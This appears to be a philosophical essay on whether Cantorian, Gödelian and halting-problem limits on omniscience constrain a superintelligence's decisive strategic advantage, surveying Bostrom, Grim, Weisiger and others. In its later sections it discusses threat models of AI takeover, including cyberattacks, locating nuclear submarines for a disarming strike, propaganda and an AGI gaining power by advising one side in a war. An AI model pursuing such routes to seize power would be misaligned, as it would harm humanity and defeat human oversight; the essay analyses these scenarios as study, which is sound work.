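# Do the logical limits on omniscience limit a superintelligence's strategic advantage?

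## The limits on omniscience and the question they raise

Omniscience is complete or maximal knowledge. In theology, philosophers usually list it with omnipotence and perfect goodness among the attributes of God, and much of the careful work on it is about whether any being could have it. Three results in mathematics and logic bear on that question. Georg Cantor proved in 1891 that every set has more subsets than members. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent formal system of the usual kind can prove every truth of arithmetic, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can answer certain questions about what machines will do. Some philosophers have concluded from such results that nothing could know everything.

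If they are right, the conclusion also holds for artificial minds, which people have begun to talk about much as they once talked about God. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, calls discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with human ability in every area) "downright eschatological". The essay connects spending on giant data centres with the idea that such a machine could "learn everything and do everything". Whether a theorem applies to that idea depends on what "everything" covers.

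### Four kinds of complete knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* first defines an omniscient being as one that knows every true proposition, where a proposition is whatever can be true or false. Many philosophers add that the being must believe no false propositions. This addition is redundant if nobody can know a truth and believe its denial at the same time. That assumption is reasonable for God but less so for a machine, which might store conflicting beliefs in different places, so it is safer here to define omniscience as knowing every truth and believing no falsehood. Lembke (2012), who defends omniscience against the Cantorian argument, uses the same definition and calls it fairly uncontroversial.

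People who say that a mind "knows everything" may mean that it knows all truths, that it knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, that it can predict all events, or that it knows itself completely. Only the first is omniscience in the strict sense, and a mind can have the others without it.

A being that knew the rules of chess and everything that follows from them would know whether White can force a win, which no human knows, but it might not know that France exists. Philosophers call knowing everything that follows from what one knows logical omniscience. It entered the literature as a problem with the logic of knowledge that Jaakko Hintikka published in 1962, in which anyone who knows one thing also knows whatever follows from it. Ordinary people plainly do not. In *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth*, the philosopher Patrick Grim (1988) recounts Hintikka's first answer,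 that his results describe a world where everybody follows the consequences of what they know as far as they lead. Grim points out that this restriction does no harm to an argument about ideal knowers.

An omniscient being would know any truths about the future, but philosophers disagree about whether there are any. Peter Geach held that there is no future to be known beyond present trends and tendencies, and open theists hold that God does not foresee free human actions. This disagreement is about time and freedom and does not involve Cantor's theorem. Even a being that foresaw every event might not be omniscient, because mathematical truths are not events and it could still be ignorant of much of pure mathematics.

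Norman Kretzmann illustrated a peculiarity of self-knowledge in 1966 with the case of Jones, a hospital patient with amnesia. Jones reads in a newspaper that Jones is in the hospital, and so learns a fact about himself without learning that *he* is in the hospital. Grim has built a separate argument against omniscience on cases like this, because nobody but Jones seems able to know what Jones would express by saying "I am in the hospital". A machine faces the simpler problem of working out what it will do, and Turing's results apply directly to that problem.

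### Cantor's theorem

A set is a collection of distinct things, and a subset is any selection from it, including none or all of them. A set with three members, *a*, *b* and *c*, has eight subsets: the empty set, {a}, {b}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c}. There are eight because each member is either in or out, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 possibilities. For a finite set, counting in this way is enough to show that it has more subsets than members.

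Counting is no help with infinite sets, so Cantor used another method. Suppose someone tries to give each member a subset of its own, in the hope of using up all the subsets. One attempt looks like this:

| Member | Its subset | Contains *a*? | Contains *b*? | Contains *c*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | {a, b} | **yes** | yes | no |
| *b* | {c} | no | **no** | yes |
| *c* | the empty set | no | no | **no** |

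The bold entries on the diagonal show whether each member belongs to its own subset. Here *a* does, but *b* and *c* do not. Reversing every entry on the diagonal changes yes, no, no to no, yes, yes, which describes the subset {b, c}. This subset cannot be in the table, because it differs from the top row's subset on *a*, the middle row's on *b*, and the bottom row's on *c*. Putting {b, c} into the table changes the diagonal, and reversing the new diagonal gives another subset that is missing.

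The same construction works for a set of any size. Given any scheme that assigns a subset to each member, let D contain exactly those members that do not belong to their own subsets. Suppose the scheme assigns D to some member *d*. If *d* belongs to D, then by definition it does not belong to its own subset, which is D. If *d* does not belong to D, then it does not belong to its own subset, so it must belong to D. Both cases are contradictory, so the scheme cannot assign D to any member. A scheme can give every member a different subset, such as the one containing only that member, but it always leaves out at least one subset. In that sense every set, including infinite ones, has more subsets than members.

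This kind of proof is called a diagonal argument. It takes any proposed list, knower or predictor and uses it to construct an item that the list, knower or predictor leaves out or gets wrong.

### Grim's argument

Grim applied the theorem to truth itself. His argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose there is a set T that contains all truths.
2. By Cantor's theorem, T has more subsets than members.
3. Pick any one truth, say that 7 + 5 = 12. For each subset of T, this truth either belongs to the subset or does not, and whichever is the case, it is a further truth that it is so. Different subsets yield different truths, because the truths are about different sets.
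4. So there are at least as many truths as there are subsets of T.
5. So there are more truths than T has members, and T leaves some truth out. It was not the set of all truths, and since the reasoning applies to any candidate, there is no such set.
6. If an omniscient being existed, what it knew would make up a set of all truths. There is no such set, and therefore no such being.

Suppose, for example, that T contains only three truths: that 7 + 5 = 12, that snow is white and that Paris is in France. T has eight subsets, and for each subset there is a truth about whether "7 + 5 = 12" belongs to it. None of those eight truths is in T. Adding them gives T eleven members and 2,048 subsets, and the gap between the number of members and the number of subsets keeps widening as T grows.

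We can also identify a truth that T omits. Call the truth that step 3 attaches to a subset the label of that subset, and let D be the set of every label that is in T but not in the subset it labels. If D's label were in T, it would be in D exactly when it was not in D, which is a contradiction. So T omits D's label. In the three-member example, no label is in T, so D is empty. The omitted truth is then that "7 + 5 = 12" is not a member of the empty set, and it is hard to imagine a plan that depends on it.

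The argument also applies to some collections smaller than the set of all truths. According to Grim, there is no set of all truths of a given type if truths about membership in sets of such truths are also of that type. He thinks truths about mathematical systems may well meet this condition. Truths about the tides do not, since a statement about which set contains a statement about the tides is not about the tides. *Truth without truths* (Catterson, 2023) makes a similar argument about all contingent truths, meaning truths that might have been false. For each set of them, there is the truth that all its members are true, and that truth is usually contingent too. The problem therefore remains even if we leave mathematics aside and consider only how the world happens to be. To avoid it, we have to consider only truths about some definite subject.

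Philosophers dispute whether the argument is sound. In the correspondence published as *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim 1993), Alvin Plantinga objected that the argument undermines itself, because it concludes that no proposition is about all propositions, and that conclusion is itself about all propositions. In *The Being That Knew Too Much*, Grim (2000) admitted to "the gravest second thoughts" on this point, but still thought the argument could be used against each new claim to omniscience as it arose. Catterson rejects the argument on the ground that truth is more like water than like dogs, in that it can't be counted, so there is no definite number of truths for Cantor's theorem to apply to. We can assume that the argument succeeds, since that is the interesting case for a question about superintelligence.

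### The halting problem

The halting problem is to find a single procedure that can tell, for any program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the usual modern proof that no program can do this.

Suppose somebody has written such a procedure, H, which always gives an answer and is always right. A programmer can then build H into another program, *q*. When *q* receives the text of a program *p*, it uses H to find out whether *p* would halt if given its own text as input. If H answers yes, *q* loops forever, and if H answers no, *q* halts. When *q* is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H answers about it. H is wrong about *q*, which contradicts the assumption that H is always right.

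This is Cantor's table again, with all programs listed down the side, their texts along the top, and each cell recording whether that program halts on that text. The diagonal records what each program does with its own text, and *q* does the opposite. Cantor's construction yields a set and Grim's a truth about a set, but Turing's yields a program that somebody could write and run, and that does the opposite of whatever H predicts. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Hamkins and Nenu quote, compares the proof to an old argument that perfect introspection is impossible because if you could work out what you were going to do ten seconds from now, you could do something else.

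Hamkins and Nenu looked for the halting problem in Turing's 1936 paper and did not find it. The word "halt" does not occur there, and Turing designed his machines to run forever. He proved that no machine can decide whether a given program will print infinitely many digits, or whether it will ever print a given symbol. The second problem is equivalent to the halting problem. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

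One of their examples shows how little it may help to have a program's full text. The program searches for twin primes, which are primes that differ by two, and prints a digit each time it finds a new pair. A student could write it in an afternoon, but no mathematician knows whether it will go on printing forever, because nobody has proved whether there are infinitely many twin primes. A machine could likewise have a perfect record of its own code and be unable to predict some of its own behaviour.

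The *Entscheidungsproblem* is the question of whether a mechanical method can decide, for any given statement, whether it is a truth of logic. In 1936, Turing showed that none can. This means no machine can be logically omniscient, because a machine that could always tell what follows from what would have such a method.

Gödel's theorem is closely related to the unsolvability of the halting problem. If a formal system that proves only truths could prove every truth about which programs halt and which don't, a machine could solve the halting problem by searching through the system's proofs. Grim applies the theorem to an ideal knower who starts from a list of basic truths that a machine could generate, and who knows everything that follows from them. If the list covers elementary arithmetic, then however much physics and biochemistry it also includes, the knower misses some truth of arithmetic,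 and adding that truth to the list leaves another one missing. Such a knower, Grim writes, "already knows too much to know everything". So even perfect logical omniscience, from any starting point of this kind, doesn't amount to knowing all truths.

A more powerful machine could answer questions that its predecessor could not, but there would still be questions about machines of its own class that it could not answer. Turing described machines with access to an oracle, an imaginary device that supplies answers no ordinary machine could compute, such as the answers to the halting problem. As *Turing or Cantor* (2026) explains, a machine with this oracle can determine whether any ordinary machine halts, but it cannot solve the halting problem for machines like itself. That requires a stronger oracle, and machines with the stronger oracle have their own halting problem. This sequence never ends,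 so the limit does not come from slow hardware or poor programming.

### Superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This standard is relative to humans, who know very little. A machine could meet it while being ignorant of almost everything, just as a grandmaster can beat a beginner without having solved chess.

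If the arguments above are sound, a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but that leaves open how far it could surpass people. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that the post conflated these two matters. The commenter agreed that superintelligence is not omniscience but still saw ample headroom above humans, meaning a large gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. The commenter's example was an AI that does whatever ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people could do, working together at a hundred times human speed. Nobody has built such an AI, and the example is a conjecture about what will one day be possible. It is correct as a point about definitions, because that AI would still have plenty to learn even though no human institution could keep up with it.

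Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The inference from "no machine can know everything" to "no machine could gain such an advantage" needs a further premise, that gaining it would require some of the knowledge the theorems put out of reach. An obvious reply is that the advantage needs only finite, practically relevant knowledge, and the truth about the empty set in Grim's argument is consistent with this reply. The program *q* is harder for the reply to handle, because it is finite and defeats a forecast by acting on it, which a human opponent might also try to do. Which claims about superintelligence, then, do these results refute?

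## What a decisive strategic advantage requires an agent to know

Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), which asks whether one AI project could get so far ahead of the others that it could dictate the future. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarised the chapter for an online reading group. On Bostrom's account, a project gains this advantage when it is far enough ahead of its rivals in capability, so it does not have to know any particular amount. The size of its lead depends mainly on how fast its AI improves, but also on how easily competitors can copy it and whether a government takes it over.

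A decisive strategic advantage depends on how capable an actor's rivals are. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine numbered levels of AI capability and point out that there may be no single level that gives an actor this advantage. An actor at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29.

Whether a strategic advantage is decisive also depends on the date. The EA Forum's short encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. The entry adds that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) includes the ability to keep one's position indefinitely.

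The same lead can give a project a larger advantage at one time than at another. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. If two projects begin this process six months apart, the follower's AI is still three months short of doing most of its own improvement when the leader's becomes strongly superintelligent. Bostrom thinks the leader could then disable the other project and make its lead permanent.

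### The American atomic monopoly

The United States had the atomic bomb in 1945, four years before the Soviet Union. Bostrom thinks that during those years, and for some time afterwards, the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann advocated launching or threatening a first strike. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a LessWrong post, thinks the United States probably could have stopped the Soviet programme but didn't press its advantage.

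Other people doubt that the bomb was enough for a decisive strategic advantage. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's summary, one commenter suggested that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and then replenished its small stock of bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. On this view, American bombers might not have got through, and Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Nobody can test either story, but they disagree about bombs, bombers and Soviet resilience, and knowing more physics would not have given the Americans more bombs or bombers, or made the Soviet Union less resilient.

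They also lacked the will. In the blog post *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale quotes President Eisenhower's reason for rejecting a preventive war: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive strategic advantage from being willing to use it, but pimpale thinks a method that an actor would never use hardly counts as an advantage, so a plague that kills nearly everyone might give one to a terrorist group but not to a democracy.

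The American nuclear monopoly is a useful test because the United States and the Soviet Union differed less in knowledge than in means. Soviet spies had passed on details of the American design, but the Soviet Union still took until 1949 to produce a bomb. Bostrom puts the Manhattan Project's peak workforce at about 130,000, most of them construction workers or plant operators. pimpale recalls that H. G. Wells had already described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, because he knew from the physics of radium that atoms held enormous energy. Wells did not know how to release that energy quickly, and nobody could have built the bomb for another thirty years.

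### Practically relevant truths

A small decision problem shows what knowledge can contribute. It has a finite list of possible states of the world, a finite list of actions, a probability p(s) for each state s, and a payoff u(a, s) for each action a in each state. The expected payoff of an action is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

The best action is the one with the highest expected payoff. Suppose a general can attack in the north, attack in the south or wait, and the enemy's reserve is equally likely to be in either place.

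| Action | Reserve in the north | Reserve in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in the north | −10 | 10 |
| Attack in the south | 10 | −10 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 |

Each attack has an expected payoff of 0, so the general should wait and take 1. If she learned where the reserve was, she would attack in the other place and get 10. Now suppose a scout who is right 70 per cent of the time reports that the reserve is in the north. Attacking in the south then has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so she should attack. She still doesn't know where the reserve is, and she will lose three such battles in ten, but the report has raised her expected payoff from 1 to 4.

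A truth is practically relevant if knowing it would change which available action has the highest expected payoff for the agent. The fact that the scout reported the north is practically relevant. It would not be if the scout were right only 52 per cent of the time, because attacking would then be worth 0.4 and the general should still wait. The scout has to be right more than 55 per cent of the time for the report to change the best action. The truth about the empty set in Grim's argument is not practically relevant here, since it has no bearing on the payoffs. Some truths are relevant only in combination. Half the code to a safe may be useless without the other half, so the definition has to cover sets of truths as well as single ones.

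Knowledge also has a maximum value in such a problem. The general cannot do better than 10, however much she learns, and once she knows where the reserve is, nothing else she could learn would change her choice. If the enemy fortified both places so well that every attack cost more than it gained, waiting would be best in either case, so the position of the reserve would no longer be practically relevant. To do better than waiting, she would need more troops or a new action. An engineer might design a machine that could cross the fortifications, but she could not use it until someone had built it.

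### Eleven contests

Moderate advantages compound when there are many contests. Suppose two sides meet in eleven independent contests, and whichever side wins most of them prevails. If one side has a chance p of winning each contest, its chance of winning at least six is

Σ C(11, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6, 7, …, 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k contests it wins. With p = 0.60 the sum is about 0.75, and with p = 0.75 it is about 0.97. Better scouts, or better judgement about what the scouts report, might account for the difference. The improvement cuts the risk of losing overall from about one in four to about one in thirty, even though the stronger side should still expect to lose two or three of the eleven contests. An agent could be wrong often, and about important things, and still win almost every time.

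Real conflict breaks the assumptions behind this result, and some of the changes are large:

| | p = 0.60 | p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins at least six of eleven independent contests | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Wins at least six when a single common cause decides all eleven | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Wins all eleven independent contests | 0.004 | 0.04 |

The contests may not be independent. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, another essay from Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) observes that present AI systems solve hard problems but also make unexpected basic mistakes. He thinks a military AGI might likewise have blind spots that enemies could find and exploit, and one blind spot could affect many contests at once. Suppose the enemy has a 20 per cent chance of finding one, and the AI's chance of winning each contest is 0.35 if the enemy finds it and 0.85 otherwise. The AI's average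 chance per contest is still 0.75, but its chance of winning most of them drops from 0.97 to 0.83.

Some failures matter much more than others. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Suppose a rival has eleven missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 0.75 chance of finding and destroying each. A single surviving submarine could destroy several of the attacker's cities, and the chance of destroying all eleven is only 0.04. To raise that chance to 0.97, the attacker would need a 0.997 chance against each submarine. It would need to be nearly certain, but only about where the submarines are and how to hit them.

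The example also gives the stronger side eleven chances, but an AI that tried to seize power and failed might not get a second chance. Opponents also adapt. Weisiger points to Ukraine, where both sides invested in jamming and netting because drones were becoming more important. An edge of 0.75 at the start might be much smaller by the sixth contest. It might equally grow if each victory brings money, computers or allies, so the simple calculation can underestimate or overestimate the stronger side.

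### Material means

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, an agent needs material resources, speed and freedom from interference as well as knowledge. More knowledge can help it get the other three, but it helps with some much more than others.

Of the routes pimpale considers, nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons need a laboratory, while cyberweapons need only a computer. Knowledge should therefore be most useful in cyberwarfare. Weisiger agrees that this is where an AGI could most plausibly far outperform people, but doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless. Defenders can keep critical systems off any network, and no cyberattack so far has disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reason to try. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because it consists of attacks by people, and a superintelligence would by definition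 be far better at finding ways in.

His argument about land war is stronger. Armies now have so much firepower that massed troops are likely to be destroyed, and defenders disperse, hide and give up territory to gain time. An AGI that could simulate all this accurately might find the best way through a prepared defence, but, he writes, "the cheapest route would still be far from free". The AGI would also lose equipment constantly, so how fast factories could replace it would limit what the AGI could do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a similar view, that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. If robotics progresses slowly, an AI with a brilliant drone design may have to wait for people to manufacture it.

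### Speed

An AI might think much faster than people, but it would still have to wait for the results of its experiments. Better theory can save some time by reducing the number of experiments needed. Staying ahead while everyone else is also working is harder. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a dissenting passage for KatjaGrace's summary, argued that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them, because the rest of the world does more research than the group can. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

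A commenter objected that the team would not have to outproduce the world if it could overcome the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. His arithmetic is persuasive for a small company without outside help. A government that already controls a large share of the world's industry would need a much smaller increase.

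The size of the jump depends on how AI develops. According to pimpale, early writers on superintelligence often imagined a program that could rewrite itself and go from human level to strong superintelligence in hours or weeks. Present systems need long training runs, so pimpale expects the same change to take months or years, which would give several projects time to make it at around the same time.

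### Freedom from interference

Rivals can also steal the leader's AI, which could let them catch up without matching the leader's research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the highest level would stop a well-resourced state that made theft a priority. A rival that couldn't steal the AI might sabotage or bomb the data centre that houses it. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that a government might even accept a risk of nuclear war if it believed the leader would otherwise destroy its sovereignty.

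Knowledge can help a leader guard its secrets, but rivals who expect it to gain a decisive strategic advantage have a reason to attack, whether or not they are right. They may also struggle to tell how close the leader is. Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* recounts how weather aircraft with paper filters picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test, yet some senior American officials still didn't believe that the US nuclear monopoly was over. A superintelligence would leave no such debris, so a leader could hide its progress more easily, and a rival could more easily misjudge that progress and bomb a data centre.

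### The case for a strategic monopoly

People who expect AI to confer a decisive strategic advantage usually think that enough intelligence would create whatever means are now missing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argued in 2025 that a state with a strategic monopoly through AI "could reshape world affairs on its own terms". The survey lists routes to such an advantage, including new weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that better sensors and targeting could make missile defence far more effective and that a lead of only months could be decisive.

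Of the routes to a decisive strategic advantage, an attack on nuclear forces depends most on knowledge, because hidden weapons are safe only while nobody can find them. An advanced AI might locate submarines from their wakes or from slight disturbances in sea temperature, as Modern War Institute describes. The same technology could help the side that hides, for example with underwater drones that imitate a submarine, so any lead might be short and hard to recognise. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike when one surviving weapon could do intolerable damage. His argument assumes that hiding nuclear weapons remains easier than finding them, which proponents of this route dispute.

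Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to act against a rival that tries to build such a monopoly. They propose a system of deterrence, described by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in which states sabotage any project that comes too close, first covertly and, as a last resort, with missiles. They therefore treat the advantage as a serious possibility and interference as the main obstacle to it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that sabotage could stop progress permanently, since better algorithms and hardware would eventually make the large data centres unnecessary.

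An agent that lacks means might also get them from other people. Commenters on KatjaGrace's summary argued about Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards each. Some thought this showed a decisive advantage on a less than global scale. Others replied that the Spaniards had many local allies and carried diseases to which the inhabitants had no immunity. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, answered that an AGI could have allies too, and might come to power by advising one side in a human war. The Spaniards knew very little about the places they conquered, and they did not plan the epidemics.

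Whether an AI could recruit help on that scale is uncertain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists among its open questions whether persuasion and propaganda alone could produce a decisive strategic advantage, what that advantage would look like, and what level of intelligence it would take. Weisiger is sceptical about persuasion because he thinks that no message, however well crafted, would make people act against their core interests, and that suspicion of AI propaganda might harden their resistance. He adds that the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq despite its ample military power.

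Part of Weisiger's case concerns knowledge. He says enemies learn to vary their choices unpredictably, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. A being that could foresee those choices would not have this problem. But a general who knew the position of every gun and every mine would still need the resources to get past them, even by the easiest route. If resources are the bottleneck, omniscience would not give a weakly equipped agent a decisive strategic advantage. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, an agent could gain one while knowing almost nothing except what bears on weapons, factories and the people who control them.

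## The finite-knowledge reply, premise by premise

If an agent can do without most knowledge, there is a natural reply to anyone who expects logic to hold a superintelligence back.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey theorems showing that certain problems can't be solved as stated. They write that such theorems limit what is possible in AI, "especially the super-intelligent one". They offer the theorems as guidelines and warnings for people who work on AI safety, and don't claim that the limits make AI harmless. The writer Kevin Kelly (2017) uses limits to question the belief that superhuman AI will arrive soon. He says one assumption behind this belief is that intelligence can expand without limit, and he thinks the evidence favours the opposite view. If the belief did depend on that assumption, any proof of a limit would count against the belief.

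According to the finite-knowledge reply, a decisive strategic advantage requires nothing unlimited:

1. The limits on omniscience show that every knower misses some truth.
2. The truths that the limits show a knower to miss are remote from practice.
3. A decisive strategic advantage requires only a finite stock of practically relevant truths.
4. Nothing in the limits prevents an agent from acquiring that stock.
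5. So the limits leave a decisive strategic advantage possible.

The conclusion is modest enough to be true even if sabotage by rivals or a lack of factories kept every machine from gaining such an advantage. It follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. Premises 1 and 2 give a reason to believe premise 4, so a counterexample to premise 2 weakens the case for the conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

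### The order of the quantifiers

It is easy to confuse "for every knower, there is a truth that it misses" with "there is a truth that every knower misses". Every lock in a street has a key that opens it, but there may be no key that opens every lock. If K(k, t) means that knower k knows truth t, the two claims are

∀k ∃t ¬K(k, t)  and  ∃t ∀k ¬K(k, t),

where ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and ¬ means "not". Diagonal arguments establish only the claim on the left. They start with a particular knower and construct a truth to fit it, so a different knower may miss a different truth.

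In *The Open Universe*, the philosopher Jenann Ismael gives a simple example. Engineers build a computer to answer any question of physical fact, and somebody asks it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Either answer would be wrong, because if it displays "no" the correct answer is "yes", and if it displays "yes" the correct answer is "no". Any other computer could answer the question correctly, as could the same computer at any other time.

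Suppose there are three such computers, A, B and C, and each can see what the others display. We ask all three whether A's answer will be "no", then ask the same question about B, and then about C.

| | Question about A | Question about B | Question about C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer A | **wrong** | right | right |
| Computer B | right | **wrong** | right |
| Computer C | right | right | **wrong** |

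Every row contains a mistake, but no column contains only mistakes. Turing (1950) made the same observation about his own theorem, writing that a question one machine cannot answer may be easy for another, and that nobody could triumph over all machines at once. Similarly, a truth of arithmetic that one formal system cannot prove can be an axiom of another.

There are indeed truths that nobody can know, though for a different reason, which the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963. Suppose a buried coin landed heads and nobody ever finds out. Then nobody can know the combined truth "the coin landed heads and nobody ever knows it", because knowing the first half would make the second half false. But a gambler betting on the coin would need to know only the first half, which somebody could have learned by digging up the coin.

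The order of the quantifiers helps the reply less when the knower has an enemy, because the enemy needs only a question that the machine it is fighting can't answer correctly, not one that defeats every machine. Turing called success against a single machine a "petty triumph" because he was comparing the human intellect with machines in general, but in a war that success might be enough.

### Finite memory

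The most secure part of the reply is the claim that every knower misses some truth. In *Problems with Omniscience*, Grim adapts his Cantorian argument to apply directly to the truths a being knows, without assuming that they form a set. He admits elsewhere that the argument may still be self-defeating. For a physical machine, however, simple counting is enough to establish the claim, because the machine can store only finitely many truths and there are infinitely many.

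A memory of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible states, but 2*n* coin tosses have 2²ⁿ possible records. However a machine encodes the records, it can represent at most one in every 2ⁿ of them. With ten bits of memory and twenty tosses, that is 1,024 of 1,048,576 records. A larger memory has the same problem with longer records. So no machine with a finite memory can know every truth, even if the Cantorian argument against omniscience fails.

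Finite memory also changes the halting problem. Turing's theorem concerns a machine with "an infinite capacity". If a program receives no input, makes no random choices and uses only *n* bits of memory, it must either halt within 2ⁿ steps or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. A larger machine can therefore find out whether the program halts by running it and counting its steps. But even 300 bits, enough to store about 37 letters of ordinary text, have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The method works in principle, but it could take more steps than any machine could ever run.

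So a superintelligence would fall short of omniscience because its memory, like a pocket calculator's, would be finite. This is no reason to think it would be strategically weak, since every conqueror in history also had a finite memory.

### Limits that bind people too

A limit that applies to both sides doesn't by itself show that they are close in ability. Turing replied to people who thought his theorem proved the superiority of the human mind that they had asserted, without proof, that no such limits apply to humans. He added that people give wrong answers too often themselves to take much pleasure in a machine's mistakes.

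Aaronson says much the same about P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists think they can't. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern quotes Aaronson's view that this limit might well apply to brains too, and that robots would "merely need to be smarter than us" to defeat humanity. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson adds that machines that overtook people would still lack a general-purpose way to automate mathematical discovery, as people do today.

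A shared limit narrows the gap between people and a superintelligence when people are already close to it. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* mentions tic-tac-toe, which people play almost perfectly. A careful ten-year-old can draw every game, and no superintelligence could do better against a perfect opponent. But Cantor's and Turing's theorems don't show that people are anywhere near the best possible performance in weapons design or military planning. Somebody would have to study those fields to show that.

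A shared limit can also favour one side. If neither side can break a good cipher, the side with secrets to keep benefits more. This qualification is serious because the weaker side in a conflict may only need to hide a few things. But ciphers are hard to break because of the computation required, not because omniscience is impossible.

### Diagonal truths close at hand

The truth that Grim's argument constructs, about which truths belong to which sets, is as remote from practice as premise 2 requires. Other arguments of the same family produce simpler truths. One that Grim calls the Divine Liar uses the sentence

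(S) X does not believe that (S) is true,

where X is any knower. If (S) is true, X doesn't believe it and so misses a truth. If (S) is false, X believes it and so believes a falsehood. Either way X is not omniscient, and nobody has had to mention an infinite set.

The standard way to block such sentences is to arrange notions of truth in levels, each applying only to statements at lower levels. Grim replies that this gives up omniscience anyway, because no notion of truth would then cover all the levels. For strategy, it matters more that (S) has no practical consequences, so a general can deploy troops without deciding whether it is true.

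Ismael's computer is harder to dismiss. The question is which word will appear on a screen. She calls this "a perfectly mundane matter of physical fact", and sorting truths into levels doesn't change what the screen will display. The engineers also can't easily isolate this question from others, because a camera may record the word, and somebody may read it and tell other people. If the computer can't predict which word it will display, it can't predict what the camera will record or what the reader will report.

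How much this matters depends on how strongly a forecast affects the thing it is about. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, thinks forecasters can practically ignore the effect when they predict the tides in New Zealand or the winner of an Oscar, but she calls it extremely disruptive in social life. Published election forecasts influence who turns out to vote, and investors act on one another's predictions. An agent that wants to dominate the world has to deal with voters, investors and generals, so it can't always ignore the effect. Other people can also exploit it, by building simple sequences that defeat a particular predictor or by doing the opposite of whatever someone predicts.

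Grim's argument from words such as "I", "here" and "now" provides another kind of everyday truth. *The Being That Knew Too Much* distinguishes knowing that a bomb will fall on a spot marked on a map from knowing that it will fall *here*. The difference matters in practice because it explains why somebody runs. But the person who drops the bomb needs only the coordinates, not the victim's thought "it will fall here". And a machine inside the target area can have its own thought of that kind, since nothing in Grim's argument prevents a machine from learning where it is. An outsider who misses truths of this kind has substitutes that guide the outsider's own actions just as well.

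Premise 2 is therefore false as stated. A more accurate version is that these truths have little practical bearing unless they concern the effects of the knower's own answers and actions, or someone has arranged for them to matter. These exceptions are a small share of all truths, but they may cover a large share of politics and war.

### A finite list that nobody supplies

Premise 3 says that the advantage requires only a finite stock of practically relevant truths. This looks almost trivial, since a finite agent with finite time can use only finitely many truths. The difficulty is finding out which truths are relevant. The general in the earlier example knew that the enemy's reserve was in the north or the south. If there is a second reserve she has never heard of, its position is also relevant, but she won't think to ask about it.

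One truth that seems to belong on any such list is that no rival has a counter-move, meaning that for every rival and every move open to that rival, the move does not defeat the plan. A planner who has examined a million moves and found an answer to each has still not shown that no other move would defeat the plan. Turing made a similar remark about the search for laws of human behaviour, writing that we know of no circumstances in which we could say "We have searched enough" and conclude that no such laws exist.

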